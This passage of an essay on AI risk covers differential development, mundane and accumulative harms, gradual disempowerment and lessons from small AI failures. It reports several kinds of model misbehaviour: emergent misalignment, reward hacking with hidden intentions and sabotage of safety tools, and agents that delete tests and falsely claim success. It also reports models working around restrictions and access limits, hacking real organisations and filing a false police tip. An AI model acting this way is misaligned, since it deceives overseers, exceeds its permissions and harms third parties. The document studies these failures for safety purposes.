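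These figures come from models of the Llama 3 generation, and the correlations may be different today. They also can't establish what causes what. If larger models do better at everything, an alignment score will rise along with general ability even if work on alignment adds nothing to that ability.

A more direct test of spillover is to train a model for an application and check whether its other abilities change. The SIMA Team did this in 2025. After training on games, its agent played better but scored about 15% lower than the original Gemini model on competition mathematics, 20% lower on difficult science questions and 8% lower on programming. The team considers these losses modest. Since none of these scores rose, there was no sign in this case of progress towards the abilities that developers fear most. A different mixture of training data might give another result, and other developers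 could repeat the test cheaply.

### Speeding up the safer applications

If applications differ in how much danger they add or remove, people can try to change the order in which they arrive. Holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make people safer is called "differential technological development". *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

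Whether protective tools arrive before dangerous capabilities can matter even when the gap is only a few months. For example, if tools for designing toxins become easy to use six months before DNA-order screening software can recognise redesigned toxins, suppliers are exposed to misuse during those months. Other promising protective tools might forecast dangers, help governments verify treaties or automate research on AI safety.

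Forethought accepts that some of these tools could also speed up AI in general. For example, automating research in one field may make it easier to automate research in another. In such cases, it would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against the benefit of the extra time to prepare if nobody built it. This is the right comparison, but people who disagree about the danger of advanced AI will reach different answers.

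Forethought also prefers speeding up good applications to slowing bad ones. One group can build a useful tool without anyone's permission, whereas a delay fails if a single competitor continues. Slowing a technology also antagonizes people who want it for good reasons. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) agrees that coordination would be difficult, but argues that delaying advanced AI by a year might lower the total risk even if other dangerous technologies kept advancing. A delay of centuries probably would not, because each extra year of AI safety research would eventually reduce risk by less than those other technologies added.

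Supporters of differential development cite AlphaFold as proof that narrow tools can advance science without the dangers of general-purpose models, so society could speed up the tools and slow down the models. Critics reply that AlphaFold will do much less for human welfare than agents able to do many kinds of work. Medicine also needs factories, trials and hospitals, so better predictions of protein structures will not cure cancer on their own. On this view, the ability to do many kinds of work makes general agents both useful and dangerous, and nobody can remove the danger and keep all the benefit.

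AlphaFold shows that narrow tools can advance separately from general models, at least for a while. The critics are right that narrow tools cannot do everything a general agent would. But the shortage of trials and factories would limit a general agent too, so the gap in medical benefits may be smaller than they suggest. Keeping the two separate is also becoming harder as general-purpose models learn to design proteins. Advancing only narrow tools would therefore give up some benefits, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the general models are.

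### Would others do the work anyway?

Stopping one project may do little to delay dangerous AI. Suppose training in generated worlds will make a dangerous kind of agent arrive six months sooner. If one company cancels its world model and a rival releases an equivalent two months later, the cancellation delays the agent by two months at most. This is a realistic worry because Google DeepMind and Alibaba are both developing video models that can train agents or robots.

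The objection applies equally to beneficial tools. Forethought acknowledges that market forces might soon have produced the same tool anyway, or that a better general model might make it obsolete. It thinks speeding up a tool is still worthwhile if the tool arrives at a crucial moment or if an early lead lasts. It favours tools that companies have little incentive to build, because the market is less likely to produce them soon.

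But every company in a race can raise this objection. If six companies each reason that the other five would carry on, none of them stops, and the full six months of preparation time is lost. The objection is a fair defence for one researcher deciding whether to join a video project, but a much weaker one for a government or a large funder, which can change what a whole field works on.

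## When is a harm mundane, and can lesser harms help safety research?

Many AI applications harm people without bringing a catastrophe noticeably closer. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his photograph to a picture of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. Williams sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based on such a match alone.

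This was a mundane harm, meaning a real harm of a familiar kind and limited scale, from which society can recover. Witnesses misidentified suspects long before computers did. The mistake hurt one family, and a lawsuit was enough to change the rule behind it. Ordinary law and engineering work well on such harms because people can study one case, find the cause and fix it before many more cases follow.

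Calling a harm mundane is a judgement about its kind and scale, not about how much its victims matter. Society recovers from a fatal car crash even though the victim does not. Mundane harms can also do more total damage than a catastrophe, as the yearly toll of human driving shows. "Recoverable" means only that society can put things right, and harms that nobody repairs may not stay mundane. Detroit took four years to put things right, and did so only because Williams went to court.

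### Can ordinary harms add up to a collapse?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks they can. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that people usually separate existential risks from social ones by how far the harm reaches and whether society can recover. This makes it easy to miss how one could turn into the other. Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, small disruptions weaken society over many years until some further shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse. The argument has four premises:

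1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions.
2. The disruptions spread between connected parts of society, such as markets, governments and armies.
3. They make one another worse.
4. As the damage grows, society becomes less able to correct itself.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of news, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society might have survived the blackout if the earlier harms had not already weakened it.

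The fourth premise carries most of the weight. Suppose society suffers *h* units of new damage each year and repairs a share *r* of the existing damage:

Damage next year = (1 − r) × damage this year + h

If *r* stays the same, the damage levels off at *h*/*r*. With 10 new units of damage a year and half of the old damage repaired each year, it settles at 20. If only a tenth is repaired each year, the damage climbs towards 100 and passes 60 after seven years, although the harm done each year has not changed. A society that would collapse at 60 is now in danger. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone has to check whether courts, regulators and newspapers are still repairing harms, as well as count the new ones.

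Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the world also recovered from the pandemic, so the example partly supports the objection. The second is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh takes this as a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But researchers have not yet built and checked a model for estimating how close a society is to collapse, so the hypothesis is hard to test for now.

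The final blow in the story, an attack on power grids, is also far from mundane. Developers already track the ability to carry out such attacks, and the story includes AI-designed pathogens as well. The mundane harms leave society too weak to withstand the attack. The hypothesis is therefore a good reason to repair mundane harms promptly, but a weaker reason to treat each of them as an existential risk.

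### Losing influence without a disaster

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs no final blow. Their premises are roughly these:

- Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
- If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
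- Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
- Influence lost in one system makes it harder to keep in the others, so people could end up unable to direct any of them, or even to meet their basic needs.

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of national income for over a century. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a strong reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If it relied on taxes from AI companies instead, it would have less to lose by ignoring workers.

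Many of the steps would not look like harms, and a regulator who counted accidents and victims would find little wrong. For example, a company might let an AI choose its suppliers because the AI chooses better, and its customers would pay less. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy could grow quickly while people's share of the decisions shrank towards zero.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to keep another in check moves the problem elsewhere. If governments redistribute the money that AI earns, for example, citizens will rely on payments from a government that no longer depends on them.

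Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out human resistance. They describe many feedback loops that make things worse and none that make them better, so in both, society slides towards ruin without serious opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible given how people have reacted to earlier technologies. An invention makes new things possible, but people decide whether to do them. Workers and voters may organise against AI, countries may adopt it at different speeds, and the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists.

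Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but people could still lose the conflict, and their strongest means of resisting may become less effective. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so if Kulveit and colleagues are right about AI replacing labour, resistance would have the best chance early, when the losses still seem small. They point out that a country that held back could fall behind richer and more automated rivals. Jedlička's objection therefore lowers the probability of gradual disempowerment but doesn't rule it out.

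Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest starting with measurement, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be temporary, because the more a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

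### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that this would draw attention away from people AI was already hurting.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments can pass only so many laws and that researchers and funders cannot work on everything, so effort spent on rogue superintelligence cannot go towards surveillance, disinformation or lost jobs. They also expect plenty of warning, because AI depends on people for its chips and electricity. A hostile AI would need people until mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran themselves, and each step towards that would be a "checkpoint" at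 which people could intervene.

The checkpoints are a reasonable answer to the fear that an AI will suddenly decide to replace humanity. They help less against an engineered pandemic, which does not require an automated economy. They also depend on people wanting to stop, but in gradual disempowerment people willingly pass every checkpoint because automation is profitable.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) add that the company heads who signed the statement stood to gain power from the rules they were proposing. The three also ask why anyone should trust a society to handle future AI if it will not do the hard work of handling today's. This is a good argument for dealing with present harms even if one worries mainly about extinction, since the same regulators and courts would have to respond to both.

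Part of the complaint is a testable factual claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Different groups read five news items about AI as an existential threat, five about its immediate harms, or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different outcomes of AI, including how likely each was and how much it would matter.

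The existential stories made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose slightly. In the second, readers of the existential stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gives the critics some support. But this difference fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

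This is strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines push present harms out of people's minds. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, while a foundation has to divide limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Tracking budgets and laws over several years would be a better test of the critics' main claim.

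Some measures address both concerns, while others address one at the expense of the other. Nearly everyone in the debate would keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. But Richards and colleagues warn that limits on publishing models, meant to prevent a catastrophe, could make AI companies less transparent and strengthen monopolies. Policymakers have to settle such conflicts one at a time, and the experiments can't help with that.

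### What small failures can teach

Researchers may also learn about greater harms from lesser ones. A weak model's misbehavior can indicate what a stronger model might do, while the mistake does little damage and researchers can repeat it as often as they like.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the answer contained a hidden security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did this. The researchers called the effect "emergent misalignment" because training on one narrow bad habit had produced bad behaviour in general.

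A second version of the experiment helps explain why. The researchers kept the flawed programs but had the user ask for insecure code for a security class, and this time the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The model had apparently learned from the purpose the examples implied as well as from the code. The experiment harmed nobody and produced a result that few people would have guessed in advance.

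In a November 2025 paper, Anthropic researchers reported a similar effect in more realistic training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by making a program report success without doing the task. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model, which had trained on real coding exercises used in developing Claude, began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises, it still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly disappeared.

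Small failures, unlike AI takeovers, are also common enough to count. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests had been converted. Severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring each occurred in about 2% of sessions. That is roughly 170 sessions for each, enough to tell whether a new model misbehaves half as often.

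Evidence from weak systems has limits, though. A weak model may fail because it loses track of its instructions, which a stronger one would not do, and a strong model may deceive people in ways a weak one can't. Behaviour in tests can also be misleading. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic on why it did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail or murder. The model's responses often included remarks that it was being tested, so the company was not confident that its behaviour was representative.

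A failure in a safety test can also exaggerate the danger if the model has misunderstood what the testers want. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results considerably, and giving it a false purpose made them worse.

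### The false police tip

Failures outside the laboratory avoid some of these problems, but the harm then falls on other people. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise in which it invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude submitted the page's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only 81 days later, when Anthropic told them.

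Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published that October, groups this with three other kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the hacking incidents it reported earlier.

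Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when a restriction blocks Claude's task, Claude works around it instead of stopping. The Hugging Face break-in followed the same pattern with much more skill. To get past an obstacle, one model shortened a link and another found an unknown software flaw. This supports the hope that researchers can study a dangerous tendency in a mild form. If training makes a model like Haiku stop and ask when a restriction blocks it, developers can check whether the same training works on a model that could break through.

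The case also shows that a good result on one test may reveal little about another kind of failure. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced earlier models' use of blackmail in tests to internet stories about evil machines, and says the company has removed the behaviour from newer models. Haiku 4.5 scored perfectly on the blackmail test but still sent a false murder tip during a routine exercise with no villain in it.

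### Do visible failures make people more careful?

Some researchers hope that a frightening but survivable accident would persuade companies and governments to act in time. The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 partly tested this idea.

The first result of OpenAI's accident was that other companies looked for similar failures. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the accident led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 test runs, and that it found three cases in which its own models had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Without OpenAI's accident, Anthropic might have taken much longer to notice them.

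Both companies then slowed somewhat. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August and said it would rewrite its safety framework. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved some teams off their usual work until they met certain security requirements. The leading companies signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test before the attempt takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

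Politicians responded as well. Sanders and Casar cited the hacking by companies' models as a reason for their bill to ban superintelligence.

These are real changes, and most came within about two months. But the pauses covered only part of the companies' work, OpenAI released Astra in September, and Axios wrote that "neither is stopping." It is hard to say how much of the caution came from the Hugging Face accident, because Astra's hacking ability would have called for new safeguards anyway.

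### Why a warning may not be enough

People can get used to failures. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing all seven people aboard, engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in its booster rockets on several flights. Each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". AI companies could make the same mistake if they began to treat a model's escape from a test as routine because no incident so far has caused deaths. Anthropic shows little sign of this yet. It suspended live internet access for all its internal tests after the smaller failures it disclosed in October.

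A fix may also remove a visible problem without removing its cause. Uber's engineers worried that their self-driving software would brake for hazards that weren't there, so they made it wait one second before emergency braking. This reduced needless stops, but the software was still poor at recognising what was in front of it. The delay was active during the fatal Arizona crash described earlier.

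With AI there is also MIRI's worry, described earlier, that repeated fixes may only teach a model to hide the problem. Suppose each fix has a 10% chance of curing the problem, a 20% chance of hiding it and a 70% chance of doing nothing. The first fix that appears to work then has a two in three chance of having only hidden the problem. Developers can improve those odds by checking each apparent success with tests that weren't used to choose the fix, and by trying to find out why the model misbehaved, as Betley's second experiment did.

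Even an accident that correctly warns of a greater danger may come too late. If METR is right that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, AI could complete tasks four times as long about seven months after an accident, and sixteen times as long after about fourteen. The European Union took more than three years to turn its first draft of the AI Act into law. Task length is only a rough guide to danger, and nobody knows how far today's accidents are from a catastrophe. But this difference in speed suggests that governments should draft rules before an accident and use the public alarm after it to pass them.

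Some dangers may come without such a warning. A virus that spreads widely on its first release leaves no time to learn from a smaller outbreak, and gradual disempowerment might never produce an identifiable accident.

### Why this does not justify harming people

Researchers can learn most of what they would from small failures without harming anyone, so the usefulness of these failures does not mean developers should allow more of them or arrange one to frighten the public. For example, Anthropic could have pointed Claude at a copy of the police form on its own computers and learned just as much about Claude's tendency to submit things it shouldn't.

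The people harmed by a real failure also did not choose to risk it. The Philadelphia police reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". None of those families had agreed to take part in an experiment. Medical researchers may not expose patients to danger without their consent merely because the results would help others, and AI developers have no better justification for doing so.

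A staged accident would be of doubtful benefit. It might produce a short pause, or it might teach people that such accidents are survivable and not worth worrying about. Whoever staged it also could not be sure of keeping it small. Airlines have become very safe by investigating every crash thoroughly and by collecting reports of near misses to learn from them before anyone dies. AI companies can do the same by reporting their failures quickly, starting with the people affected.
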